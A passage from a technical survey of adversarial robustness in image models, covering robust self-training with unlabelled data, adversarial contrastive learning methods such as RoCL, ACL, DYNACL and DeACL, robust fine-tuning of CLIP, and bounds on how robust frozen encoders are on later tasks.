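Repeating step 2 would bring the direction closer to the eigenvector, but it made no difference in practice. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the natural error was 14.18% with one round and 14.25% with four. With a smaller network, the error was 14.87% with the adversarial penalty and 18.56% with a penalty on random perturbations. The best $\varepsilon$ for CIFAR-10 was large enough to nearly destroy the images, so a perturbation set can improve natural accuracy even if some of its members don't keep their labels.

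### Adding unlabelled images to adversarial training

In 2019, two teams used unlabelled images to improve robust accuracy. Both relied on the fact that a classifier needs far fewer labels to become accurate than to become robust. An ordinary classifier can therefore label new images well enough for adversarial training to use them. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, call their version robust self-training:

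1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Run it on the unlabelled images and record its answers, which are known as pseudo-labels.
3. Train a second classifier with the TRADES loss on all the images, treating the pseudo-labels as if they were real.

For CIFAR-10, the ordinary classifier had a natural accuracy of 96.0%. The unlabelled images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection from web searches that also contains the CIFAR-10 images. Most of its pictures show something outside the ten classes, so the team trained another network to pick the 50,000 most likely images for each class, 500,000 in all. They then compared several ways of using them, with $\varepsilon=8/255$ and a PGD attack tuned against their own model:

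| Training | Unlabelled images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | None | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0% |
| TRADES, with only the consistency term on unlabelled images | 500,000 | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 89.7% | 62.5% |

The third row applies the consistency term to unlabeled images, which is possible because the term needs no label, but this gains only about one point of robust accuracy. Adding pseudo-labels for the same images gains seven. Carmon and colleagues suggest that fixing the targets in advance matters because the ordinary classifier that produces them is so accurate. A model in the middle of adversarial training is less accurate, so its predictions make poorer targets.

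A second experiment measured how much robustness is lost without true labels. SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, has 73,000 core training images and 531,000 extra ones. Training on the core set alone gave 75.3% robust accuracy at $\varepsilon=4/255$. Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels raised it to 86.0%, nearly as much as adding them with their true labels, which gave 86.4%.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, reached a similar result with fewer labels. They kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and removed them from another 32,000. Their best method combined Mądry-style training on pseudo-labels with a consistency term. It reached 54.1% robust accuracy against a 20-step attack, compared with 32.5% from the 4,000 labelled images alone and 55.5% with all 36,000 labels. When they used the consistency term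 without pseudo-labels, a ten-step PGD search gave 6.4 points more robust accuracy than a one-step search in the style of virtual adversarial training, so the one-step search, though sufficient for natural accuracy, is too weak for robust accuracy.

These gains can shrink under a stronger attack. When Uesato and colleagues added 200,000 web images to the full labelled CIFAR-10 set, their network beat a TRADES network of the same depth by 5.1 points under the 20-step attack. Under an attack that tries each wrong class in turn, with many restarts, its lead fell to 0.8 points. A much deeper network increased the lead to 3.7 points.

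### Why wrong pseudo-labels do little harm

Uesato and colleagues also deliberately made the pseudo-labels worse by training the ordinary classifier on as few as 500 images, which raised its error rate from 7% to 48%. Robust accuracy hardly changed until the error rate passed 23%. Even at a 48% error rate, robust accuracy was 6.3 points higher than without unlabelled images. They argue that the model mainly learns from unlabelled images to keep its prediction the same under perturbation, which it can learn even from an image with the wrong label.

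A simple mathematical model gives another reason. Suppose the inputs of two classes are scattered widely around $\mu$ and $-\mu$. One way to build a classifier is to multiply each input by its label, $+1$ or $-1$, and average the results. Each correctly labelled input contributes $\mu$ to the average, and each wrongly labelled one contributes $-\mu$. If 60% of the pseudo-labels are right, the average is $0.2\mu$ plus noise, and the noise shrinks as the number of inputs grows. The classifier depends only on the direction of the average, so the factor of 0.2 does not matter.

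Carmon and colleagues proved that, in this model, enough unlabelled inputs can bring the expected robust error down to 0.1% with only as many labels as a classifier needs for a natural error of one third. No method can get a robust error much below one half from those labelled examples alone if the inputs have enough dimensions. The proof assumes that the unlabelled inputs come from the same two classes as the labelled ones.

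### Robust self-training and the accuracy trade-off

Raghunathan and colleagues asked whether robust self-training also removes the drop in natural accuracy. They wrote its general objective as a weighted sum of four losses: an ordinary loss and a robust loss on the labelled data, and the same two on the pseudo-labelled data. The robust loss can come from TRADES or Mądry-style training.

They proved a result for linear regression without noise, assuming that perturbations never change the true output and that unlimited unlabelled data are available. The method considers only weights that fit the labelled examples and give a constant output across each perturbation set. It picks the ones whose predictions on unlabelled data are closest to those of an ordinary model. The resulting natural error is no higher than the ordinary model's, and the robust error equals the natural error. The true weights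 also satisfy both conditions, so moving the ordinary model to the nearest point that satisfies them cannot take it further from the truth.

The same principle fixes the problem in the three-number example from the previous section, where the correct weights were $(1,0,0)$ but an extra training example moved the ordinary model's weights from $(0,0,0)$ to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$. If the first number has variance 1 and the second has variance 4, this change raises the average squared error from 1 to 1.25. We can use unlabelled data to estimate the variances, and then find which of the weights that fit both training examples give the predictions closest to the ordinary model's. These weights are $(0.8,0.2,0)$, and their error is only 0.2.

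Neural networks benefit less. On CIFAR-10, robust self-training with the Mądry-style loss reached 91.8% natural and 58.5% robust accuracy, 4.5 and 12.7 points higher than Mądry and colleagues' network. Its natural accuracy was still 3.4 points below that of ordinary training, so the trade-off shrank but did not disappear.

### A model that always gives the same output

All of these methods use some labels. Without any, a model could reduce the consistency term to zero, its lowest possible value, by giving every input the same output, since no perturbation could change that output. Such a model would be useless because its output would carry no information about the input.

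When Uesato and colleagues used neither pseudo-labels nor a fixed copy of the weights for the clean prediction, their model learned to give all classes equal probability on the unlabelled images. Its test accuracy was close to chance even on clean images, even though the training set included labelled images. They describe this as an informal observation that may depend on their settings. Carmon and colleagues let the update change both the clean and the perturbed predictions and did not see this collapse.

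Penalising uncertain predictions does not solve the problem, because a model that always answers "cat" with complete confidence is both certain and consistent. When Carmon and colleagues added such a penalty, robust accuracy on a small network fell from 53.6% to 52.9% at the lowest weight they tried and to 15.4% at the highest.

A model whose output isn't constant can also be consistent and wrong. Swapping the "cat" and "dog" outputs of an accurate, robust classifier makes it label cats as dogs and dogs as cats, but leaves its consistency term unchanged. Training therefore needs something outside the consistency term to tie the outputs to the content of the inputs.

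### Four possible anchors

A few labels connect a model's outputs directly to the classes that matter. Pseudo-labelling assumes that the unlabelled inputs belong to those classes and that a classifier trained on the few labels is mostly right about them. If that classifier systematically labels deer as horses, adversarial training trains the next model to classify a deer as a horse under every permitted change to the picture. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) still describes pseudo-labelling followed by adversarial training as the usual method, so this risk remains current. *C-Score* (2026) warns that confident predictions may no longer be reliable when unlabelled data come from a different distribution. In experiments by Uesato and colleagues, going from 200,000 to 500,000 web images lowered accuracy under the strong attack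 from 53.4% to 49.0%. They attribute this to the larger share of images from outside the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues found less sensitivity, with 500,000 random images bringing almost no gain but doing no harm.

**Negative examples.** Contrastive learning pushes the representations of different images apart, which prevents the encoder from giving every image the same representation. If it did so on a batch of $N$ images with two views each, it could match views only by chance, and its loss would be $\ln(2N-1)$, or about 6.2 for 256 images. Kim and colleagues use negative examples in RoCL, where the attack is designed to make the encoder confuse one image with another. This method assumes that different images should have different representations, which is often false for classification. In a batch of 256 images spread evenly over ten classes, about 25 of the other 255 belong to the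 same class as any given image, and the loss pushes them away too. The encoder may also distinguish images by a feature that is irrelevant to the later task, such as colour, and do so consistently under attack.

In masked-word prediction, the model predicts a word hidden from the text, and the hidden word is the answer. A model that ignores the context can at best predict how common each word is, so it has a higher loss than one that uses the context. ALUM, a method for training language models, combines this kind of target with a consistency term. This target assumes that the hidden word is still the right answer after the perturbation. In "The ___ bird catches the worm", the answer is "early", but if the adversary can change "worm" to "fish", "early" is no longer an obvious choice. The targets also reflect what people wrote, whether or not it was true, so the model can learn to consistently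 repeat a mistake that is common in the training text.

One method trains the new model to match, on each perturbed input, the output that a frozen earlier model gives for the clean input. Because these targets are fixed and differ between inputs, a model that gave the same output for every input would have a high loss. Researchers have used this method to make CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions, more robust without new labels. Robust self-training also takes its targets from a frozen model, but that model learned from class labels. Matching a frozen model makes sense only if its clean outputs are worth preserving. If it gives nearly the same representation to two objects that a later task must tell apart, the new model will learn to do the same, even on perturbed inputs.

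## Adversarial training of contrastive encoders

Adversarial attacks on contrastive encoders don't require labeled images. The contrastive loss treats each image as its own class, with another view of the same image as the right answer, so an adversary can search for a perturbation that makes the encoder mistake one image for another. Kim and colleagues call this an instance-wise attack and built RoCL (robust contrastive learning) on it.

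### One step of RoCL training

RoCL uses a form of the contrastive loss that allows a view to have several correct matches. Let $u$ be a view, $P$ the set of views that should match it (the positives) and $N$ a set of views of other images (the negatives). With $z$ for the output of the projection head, the loss is

$$L(u;P,N)=-\log\frac{\sum_{p\in P}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_u,z_p)/\tau)}{\sum_{p\in P}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_u,z_p)/\tau)+\sum_{n\in N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_u,z_n)/\tau)}.$$

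One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of 512 images and make two random views of each, $t(x)$ and $t'(x)$, by cropping, flipping and changing the colours.
2. Run seven rounds of PGD on $t(x)$ to increase $L(t(x)+\delta;\{t'(x)\},N)$, changing no pixel value by more than 8/255. Call the result $t_{\text{adv}}(x)$.
3. Compute the training loss, in which the attacked view counts as a second correct match:
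$$L\big(t(x);\{t'(x),t_{\text{adv}}(x)\},N\big)+\lambda\,L\big(t_{\text{adv}}(x);\{t'(x)\},N\big).$$
4. Update the encoder and the projection head to reduce the batch average of this loss.

Kim and colleagues set $\tau=0.5$ and $\lambda=1/256$. If $t(x)$ has a similarity of 0.8 to $t'(x)$ and 0.2 to each of four views of other images, the contrastive loss is 0.79. If the attack lowers the first similarity to 0.1 and raises one of the others to 0.7, the loss rises to 2.08, and the view most similar to $t(x)$ now comes from a different image.

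The update moves the attacked view's representation back towards that of the original image, but only weakly. The first term sums over the positives before taking the logarithm, so it can be fairly low even when only one of them matches $t(x)$. If $t(x)$ has a similarity of 0.8 to $t'(x)$ and 0.1 to the attacked view, the gradient for the second similarity is only a quarter as large as for the first. The second term is a separate loss for the attacked view, but its weight, $\lambda$, is tiny. In a shorter training run, raising $\lambda$ to 1/16 lowered robust accuracy from 38.1% to 35.1%.

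The attack does not need the other images. When Kim and colleagues changed it to increase only the squared distance from $t'(x)$, robust accuracy was 40.12%, compared with 40.27% for the contrastive loss. The choice of distance mattered more, as robust accuracy was only 9.30% when the attack targeted cosine similarity.

### The 2020 results

Kim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 passes over the data, then froze it and added a linear classifier. They tested it with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255:

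| Training | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.25% | 0.63% |
| RoCL | 83.71% | 40.27% |
| RoCL with a robust linear layer | 80.43% | 47.69% |
| Mądry-style training, with labels | 81.63% | 44.50% |
| TRADES, with labels | 77.03% | 48.01% |

Ordinary contrastive learning gives almost no robustness, and RoCL adds about 40 points without using labels to train the encoder. RoCL was also robust to kinds of perturbation absent from its training. Under an $\ell_1$ limit, which restricts the total size of the pixel changes, its accuracy was 76.17% at the larger of two attack sizes, compared with 53.79% for TRADES.

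The third row comes from what Kim and colleagues call robust linear evaluation. The encoder stays frozen, but the linear classifier trains on images that a ten-step PGD attack has perturbed to raise the loss on their true labels. The classifier can then learn to rely less on the parts of the representation that an attacker can easily change.

Kim and colleagues describe RoCL as comparable to TRADES. The accuracies under attack, 47.69% for RoCL and 48.01% for TRADES, fit that description but are unusually favourable to RoCL. RoCL's figure comes from a linear layer trained with the labels of the CIFAR-10 training images, on attacks that also used those labels. Ordinary linear evaluation needs labels too, so neither RoCL classifier is label-free. When the attack could change each pixel value by 16/255, accuracy fell to 15.53% for RoCL with the robust layer and 22.55% for TRADES. With the larger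 ResNet-50 at 8/255, TRADES reached 53.49% and RoCL 45.33%.

The TRADES baseline was also weak. In *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*, Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES and measured 81.00% natural accuracy and 53.27% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD. Their reproduction of RoCL, with a robust linear layer, reached 47.82% robust accuracy, which is close to the original figure but more than five points below their TRADES result.

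### RoCL under AutoAttack

All of these figures come from PGD, which seems to overstate RoCL's robustness more than that of similar methods. *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports 39.54% for RoCL under PGD, near the original result, but only 23.38% under AutoAttack. *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Luo, Wang and Wang, 2023) reports 26.12% under AutoAttack, and 29.69% with a robust linear layer. Mądry-style training with labels reached 46.23% in the same comparison.

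The 16-point gap between the two attacks suggests gradient masking, which Li and colleagues found in some TRADES runs. Kim and colleagues had found that a longer attack made little difference, with 100 steps of PGD lowering accuracy only to 39.74%. That result doesn't rule out gradient masking, because extra steps help little if the gradients are misleading.

However, Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, report 40.8% for RoCL under AutoAttack at 8/255, less than three points below their PGD figure. They used ResNet-50, but network size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Kim and colleagues found a difference of only three points between the two sizes under PGD. The disagreement remains unexplained, and the 2020 figures are best read as loose upper limits.

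### Adversarial Contrastive Learning

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, developed a similar method in the same year. Their method, ACL, perturbs both views of an image, choosing the two perturbations together to make the views look as different as possible to the encoder. It then adds two contrastive losses with equal weight, one for the clean pair and one for the attacked pair:

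$$\ell(\tilde x_i,\tilde x_j)+\ell(\tilde x_i+\delta_i,\tilde x_j+\delta_j).$$

Jiang and colleagues also tried using only the attacked pair, and matching one attacked view with one clean view. The two-loss version, which they call dual stream, worked best.

ACL also modifies batch normalisation, which many image networks use to rescale each feature according to its average and spread in the batch. Clean and attacked images have different averages and spreads, and normalising them together harms both natural and robust accuracy. ACL therefore keeps one set of normalisation parameters for clean images and one for attacked images, and shares all other weights. At test time, it uses the set for attacked images.

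Jiang and colleagues did not freeze the encoder in their main test. They used it as the starting point for TRADES training with labels, and compared it with two other starting points:

| Starting point | CIFAR-10 natural | CIFAR-10 robust (PGD) | CIFAR-100 robust (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 79.90% | 49.36% | 23.07% |
| Selfie | 80.05% | 49.83% | 24.75% |
| ACL | 82.19% | 52.82% | 28.33% |

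Selfie is an image counterpart of masked-word prediction. It hides patches of a picture, and the network has to choose the right patch for each gap. Adversarial training on this task raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only half a percentage point, a much smaller gain than ACL's.

Pretraining helps most when labels are scarce. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels, Uesato and colleagues' best method reached 50.43% robust accuracy, and starting from ACL raised this to only 51.09%. With 1% of the labels, or 500 images, their method fell to 30.46%, while the ACL version reached 50.67%. When Luo and colleagues repeated the 1% experiment with ACL, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.65%, so most of the benefit remains under a stronger attack.

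In tests by Luo and colleagues, a frozen ACL encoder with an ordinary linear layer scored 37.62% under AutoAttack. This was far better than RoCL's score but almost nine points below the score from training with labels. Later work traced the shortfall to several features of contrastive learning itself.

### Negatives from the same class

Gupta and colleagues argue that false negatives, the pairs of same-class images that a contrastive loss pushes apart, make an encoder fragile. If the loss pushes every image away from every other, the representations spread almost evenly over the available space. Each class then covers a wide region close to its neighbours, so many images lie near a class boundary, and a small perturbation is enough to move them across it.

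To test this, they trained two encoders on CIFAR-10 with a contrastive loss and no adversarial training. One encoder used labels to avoid false negatives. In that encoder, images of different classes were on average 1.98 times as far apart as images of the same class, compared with 1.19 times in the encoder without labels. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of only 1/255, the encoder with labels had 24.3% accuracy and the other had 13.7%.

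Self-distilled encoders offer another test, because they have no negatives. BYOL and DINO, for example, train a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself on another view of the same image. Gupta and colleagues attacked several publicly available ImageNet models with AutoAttack at 0.25/255:

| Network | Contrastive | Self-distilled | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.41% (SimCLR) | 17.34% (BYOL) | 16.16% |
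| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 27.88% (MoCo v3) | 51.46% (DINO) | 46.99% |

This agrees with the argument, although BYOL and DINO also differ from the contrastive methods in other ways. Still, neither method is robust. Under PGD at 1/255, BYOL's accuracy was 1.89% and DINO's was 14.14%, about half that of the transformer trained with labels.

To reduce false negatives, Gupta and colleagues stop treating another image as a negative once its representation is similar enough to that of the image in question. Representations are unreliable early in training, so the similarity threshold starts at 0.99 and gradually falls to 0.7. For SimCLR, this raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 13.7% to 19.3%. The benefit was smaller with adversarial training, where a similar change raised accuracy at 8/255 from 40.8% to 43.1% for RoCL and from 39.8% to 41.3% for ACL. False negatives therefore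 seem to explain a large part of the fragility of ordinary contrastive encoders, but only a little of what remains after adversarial training.

### Strong augmentation

Contrastive learning needs heavily altered views of each image to prevent shortcuts such as matching by colour, but adversarial training works best on images that resemble the test images. Luo and colleagues measured this conflict on CIFAR-10. By one statistical measure, the usual contrastive views differ from the test images six times as much as the mildly shifted and flipped images used in supervised adversarial training.

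Strong cropping can also remove the features that identify an image's class. With mild changes, any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel value, so their perturbation sets at 8/255 do not overlap. But small crops from a picture of a bird and a picture of a cat may both be plain black. No encoder can tell these crops apart, so the assumption that a perturbation set keeps its label fails even without an adversarial perturbation.

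Luo and colleagues varied the strength of the augmentation in ACL from 0, which only flips images, to 1, the usual setting. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.62% at full strength and 41.79% at half strength, while natural accuracy fell as the augmentation became weaker. Similarly, when Kim and colleagues trained TRADES with RoCL's augmentations, its robust accuracy under PGD dropped from 48.01% to 42.71%. They ran this experiment to show that augmentation did not explain RoCL's success, but the result also suggests that augmentation was limiting RoCL's robustness.

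No fixed augmentation strength closed the gap, so Luo and colleagues changed the strength during training. Their method, DYNACL, trains for 1,000 passes over the data, starting at strength 1 and lowering it by 0.05 after every 50 passes. Meanwhile, the weight on the clean loss falls from 1 to about 1/3, and the weight on the adversarial loss rises from 1 to about 5/3. The encoder first learns useful features from very different views, then learns to be robust on nearly normal images. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 45.04%.

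A second stage, DYNACL++, uses TRADES again. It clusters the clean representations, then runs 25 passes of TRADES training with the cluster numbers as pseudo-labels. Robust accuracy reached 46.46%, just above the 46.23% of Mądry-style training with true labels, although natural accuracy was 4.5 points lower. On CIFAR-100, training with labels was three points better. DYNACL++ had a clear advantage on STL-10, where most training images are unlabelled (100,000, compared with 5,000 labelled ones), scoring 47.21% against 29.21% for training with labels.

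Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, had already found another way to reduce the conflict. Attackers in the test perturb whole images, so their method, AdvCL, perturbs the whole image in training too and uses it as a third view, next to two clean crops:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(\tau_1(x),\tau_2(x),x+\delta\big).$$

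Here $\tau_1(x)$ and $\tau_2(x)$ are the two crops. AdvCL also adds a view containing only the fine detail of the image, and pseudo-labels from clusters found by an encoder pretrained on ImageNet. It reached 42.57% accuracy under AutoAttack. When Luo and colleagues replaced the ImageNet encoder with one trained on CIFAR-10 alone, accuracy fell to 37.46%, no better than ACL, so much of AdvCL's advantage came from the extra data.

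### When an attacked view resembles another image

A successful instance-wise attack creates a conflict in the next update. Suppose the attack has moved a view of a cat close to the representation of a truck. The contrastive loss pulls the clean and attacked views of the cat together, which moves the clean view towards the truck, but it also pushes the cat and the truck apart. Yu and colleagues call this identity confusion.

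Their solution is to make the attacked view do most of the moving. They split the similarity of a clean representation $z_i$ and an attacked one $z_j$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{sim}^\alpha(z_i,z_j)=\alpha\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(z_i,z_j)+(1-\alpha)\,\overline{\mathrm{sim}}(z_j,z_i),$$

where the bar means that the update moves only the first of the two representations and treats the second as constant. At $\alpha=0.5$, this is the usual symmetric loss. At $\alpha=0$, only the attacked view moves, as in virtual adversarial training. At $\alpha=1$, only the clean view moves, and the encoder collapsed: all images ended up at a single point. Values somewhat below 0.5 worked best, with performance dropping again below 0.2.

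Yu and colleagues combined this with a heavier penalty on negatives close to the view being compared. With an ordinary linear layer, the two changes raised RoCL's robust accuracy under PGD from 38.98% to 42.96% and its natural accuracy from 83.84% to 85.69%. AdvCL's robust accuracy rose less, from 51.00% to 52.65%. PGD greatly overstated RoCL's robustness in other evaluations, so RoCL's improvement is weak evidence until AutoAttack confirms it.

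### Learning the representation first

All of these methods try to learn a useful representation and make it robust at the same time. Zhang and colleagues (2022) separate the two tasks. Their method, DeACL, first trains an ordinary SimCLR encoder and freezes it. It then trains a second encoder $f$, using the frozen encoder's output $z_1(x)$ as the target for each image:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[d\big(f(x),z_1(x)\big)+\lambda\,d\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}),f(x)\big)\Big].$$

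Here $d$ is a distance based on cosine similarity, $\lambda=2$, and a five-step PGD search chooses $x_{\text{adv}}$ to move $f(x_{\text{adv}})$ away from $z_1(x)$. This is the TRADES objective with a target vector in place of the label. The first term keeps the clean output accurate, and the second is a consistency term. The TRADES theorem does not cover this objective because it has no fixed set of classes.

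DeACL reached 80.17% natural accuracy, 53.95% under PGD and 45.31% under AutoAttack, about the same as DYNACL. It also needed much less compute. Zhang and colleagues report 0.45 GPU-days for DeACL, compared with 3.18 for RoCL and 12.60 for AdvCL. Self-supervised learning takes many more passes over the data than learning with labels, and adversarial training makes each pass several times slower. DeACL does one after the other, so their training times add instead of multiplying.

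The separation also removes the conflict over augmentation, because the second stage can use mild augmentations. When Zhang and colleagues used strong augmentations in that stage, AutoAttack accuracy fell to 6.93%. Adding negatives to the second stage also reduced accuracy, to 34.18%. This stage does not need negatives because the fixed targets already prevent the representations from collapsing.

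Since the first stage is separate, any self-supervised encoder can supply the targets. The final accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.14% with BYOL, 45.31% with SimCLR, and 46.29% with MoCo v2, another contrastive method. BYOL was not a better source of targets, even though it was more resistant to very small attacks as an ordinary encoder.

### How the final layer affects the comparison

A paper can make the same encoder look weak or strong by changing how it adds the classifier. Luo and colleagues tested several encoders in three ways on CIFAR-10. Each figure is the accuracy under AutoAttack:

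| Encoder | Ordinary linear layer | Robust linear layer | Adversarial fine-tuning of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry-style, with labels | 46.23% | 47.00% | 48.96% |
| RoCL | 26.12% | 29.69% | 45.02% |
| ACL | 37.62% | 40.91% | 49.46% |
| AdvCL, without ImageNet | 37.46% | 37.28% | 48.58% |
| DYNACL | 45.04% | 45.72% | 50.54% |
| DYNACL++ | 46.46% | 47.95% | 50.31% |

With an ordinary linear layer, the best and worst encoders are 20 points apart. The gap shrinks to less than six points after adversarial fine-tuning with labels, so much of the final robustness must come from the fine-tuning. Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, likewise found that full adversarial fine-tuning greatly improved contrastive encoders but hardly changed encoders that had already learned from labels. Only the first column comes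 close to measuring what an encoder learned without labels.

### Encoders trained with captions

CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions instead of pairs of crops. Its image encoder and text encoder learn to give similar vectors to a picture and its caption, and the other captions in the batch serve as negatives. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose caption has the vector most similar to the picture's. Training CLIP takes a lot of compute, so people usually make it robust by fine-tuning the pretrained image encoder. TeCoA and FARE both do this, but with different training targets.

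TeCoA uses labelled images. Let $f$ be the image encoder and $g(c_k)$ the text encoder's vector for the caption of class $k$. TeCoA minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\;-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x+\delta),g(c_y))/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x+\delta),g(c_k))/\tau)}.$$

This is Mądry-style training in which the caption vectors act as the final layer. FARE needs no labels or captions. It keeps a frozen copy $f_0$ of the original image encoder and minimises

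$$\mathbb{E}\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\;\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

TeCoA penalises only changes that matter for the classes in the fine-tuning data. This is efficient if later tasks use the same classes, but nothing in the loss preserves other distinctions that CLIP learned. If the labels include "dog" but no breeds, for example, the encoder may lose its ability to tell breeds apart.

FARE penalises changes to the image embedding in any direction. If $f(x+\delta)$ stays close to $f_0(x)$, its similarity to every possible caption also stays close to the original value, including captions not considered during fine-tuning. A system built on the original encoder can then use the new one without retraining. A drawback is that FARE also trains the encoder to preserve details that no later task needs. Both methods leave the text encoder unchanged, so neither addresses altered captions.

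FARE compares the attacked output directly with the frozen target, so its loss has one term where DeACL's has two. Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried this direct comparison in DeACL and found that it worked less well than the two-term loss. They used cosine distance and small encoders on CIFAR-10, so their result is only weak evidence that the same holds for CLIP.

### Defending public encoders

Many developers now download a pretrained encoder instead of training one. An attacker can download the same encoder and look for perturbations that disrupt its representations, without knowing what the developers will use it for. These perturbations often still work after the developers fine-tune their copy. One earlier defence, Gen-AF, raised accuracy under these attacks from 35.58% to 62.28%, but lowered natural accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%.

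Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, try to avoid this loss by combining three encoders. Two are public encoders from different self-supervised methods, which the defender fine-tunes on labeled attacked images. The defender trains the third only on clean local data. The system weights the encoders' outputs by confidence because networks tend to be more confident about inputs that resemble their training data. The third encoder should therefore have the most influence on clean images, and the other two on attacked ones.

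Lei and colleagues tested the defence, ZePAD, on encoders from 11 training methods, including BYOL and DINO. For encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, average natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.57% with the defence and 93.34% without it. The "zero sacrifice" in the paper's title holds on average but not for every encoder. Natural accuracy rose by 1.93 points for DINO but fell by 0.90 for BYOL and by 3.83 for a contrastive encoder trained with labels. On SVHN, the average rose from 66.41% to 94.59%, probably because the defender's own training used SVHN images.

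ZePAD's reported gains in robust accuracy are as high as about 73%, but they come from an easier test than the RoCL and ACL experiments. ZePAD's attacker computes perturbations on the public encoder, before the defender has changed anything, whereas RoCL's PGD tests used the gradients of the defended network.

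## Whether a robust representation makes later tasks robust

RoCL, DYNACL and DeACL produce encoders that keep much of their accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but a developer may use an encoder for tasks that nobody has tested. Only a proof could guarantee robustness on those tasks. The TRADES theorem does not provide one, because its consistency term depends on a classifier's score for one particular task, and an encoder has no such score during pretraining.

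A similar theorem for pretraining would have to meet three conditions:

1. It limits the boundary error of a later task by a quantity that we can measure without that task's labels.
2. It holds for every task in a stated family, such as all two-class tasks that use a linear classifier.
3. The limit is close to the true error. A proof that the error is at most 100% is useless.

### The margin of a linear classifier

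In the simplest case, the encoder $f$ stays frozen and the later task adds a linear classifier with weights $w$, whose answer is the sign of $w\cdot f(x)$. Let $s(x)$ be the furthest that any member of the perturbation set moves the representation:

$$s(x)=\max_{x'\in B(x)}\|f(x')-f(x)\|.$$

The score of a perturbed input is

$$w\cdot f(x')=w\cdot f(x)+w\cdot\big(f(x')-f(x)\big).$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is never larger in size than $\|w\|\,s(x)$. The answer therefore cannot flip if $|w\cdot f(x)|>\|w\|\,s(x)$.

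For example, if $w=(3,4)$, which has length 5, and $f(x)=(0.6,0.3)$, the score is $1.8+1.2=3$. If perturbations move the representation by at most 0.5, the score changes by at most 2.5 and stays positive. If they can move it by 0.7, the score can fall by 3.5 to $-0.5$, as it does when the representation moves to $(0.18,-0.26)$.

Dividing both sides by $\|w\|$ turns the condition into a comparison of distances. The representation lies $|w\cdot f(x)|/\|w\|$ from the decision boundary, and the answer stays the same if no perturbation moves the representation that far. The boundary error is therefore at most the share of inputs whose representations lie within $s(x)$ of the boundary.

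We can compute $s(x)$ without labels, and the argument works for every linear classifier. But a small $s$ is not enough by itself, because dividing every representation by 10 shrinks both $s$ and all distances to the boundary tenfold. A task may also depend on a difference that the encoder barely represents. If two images from different classes have representations only 0.1 apart, any boundary between them is within 0.05 of at least one, so we can't guarantee robustness for that image if its $s$ is 0.06.

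### Tests on frozen encoders

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved a version of this condition for several classes. Let $W_j$ be the weights for class $j$, and let $y$ be the class that the classifier chooses for the clean input. The answer stays the same under every permitted perturbation if

$$s(x)\le\min_{j\neq y}\frac{W_y\cdot f(x)-W_j\cdot f(x)}{\|W_y-W_j\|}.$$

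They also proved a bound on the loss. For cross-entropy, with probability at least $1-\rho$ over a sample of $n$ images,

$$L_{\text{adv}}-L\;\le\;2\max_j\|W_j\|\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s(x_i)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}.$$

Here $L$ is the expected clean loss, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the expected worst-case loss, and $C$ is an upper limit on the loss for any one image. The last term covers sampling error. With 10,000 images and $\rho=0.05$, it is about 1.4% of $C$.

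Nern and colleagues tested both results on two encoders that had gone through adversarial training with labels, one on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. They froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier for three new tasks: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of scenery). The last column shows the share of images that met the condition above:

| Encoder | New task | Average $s$ | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Met the condition |
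|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
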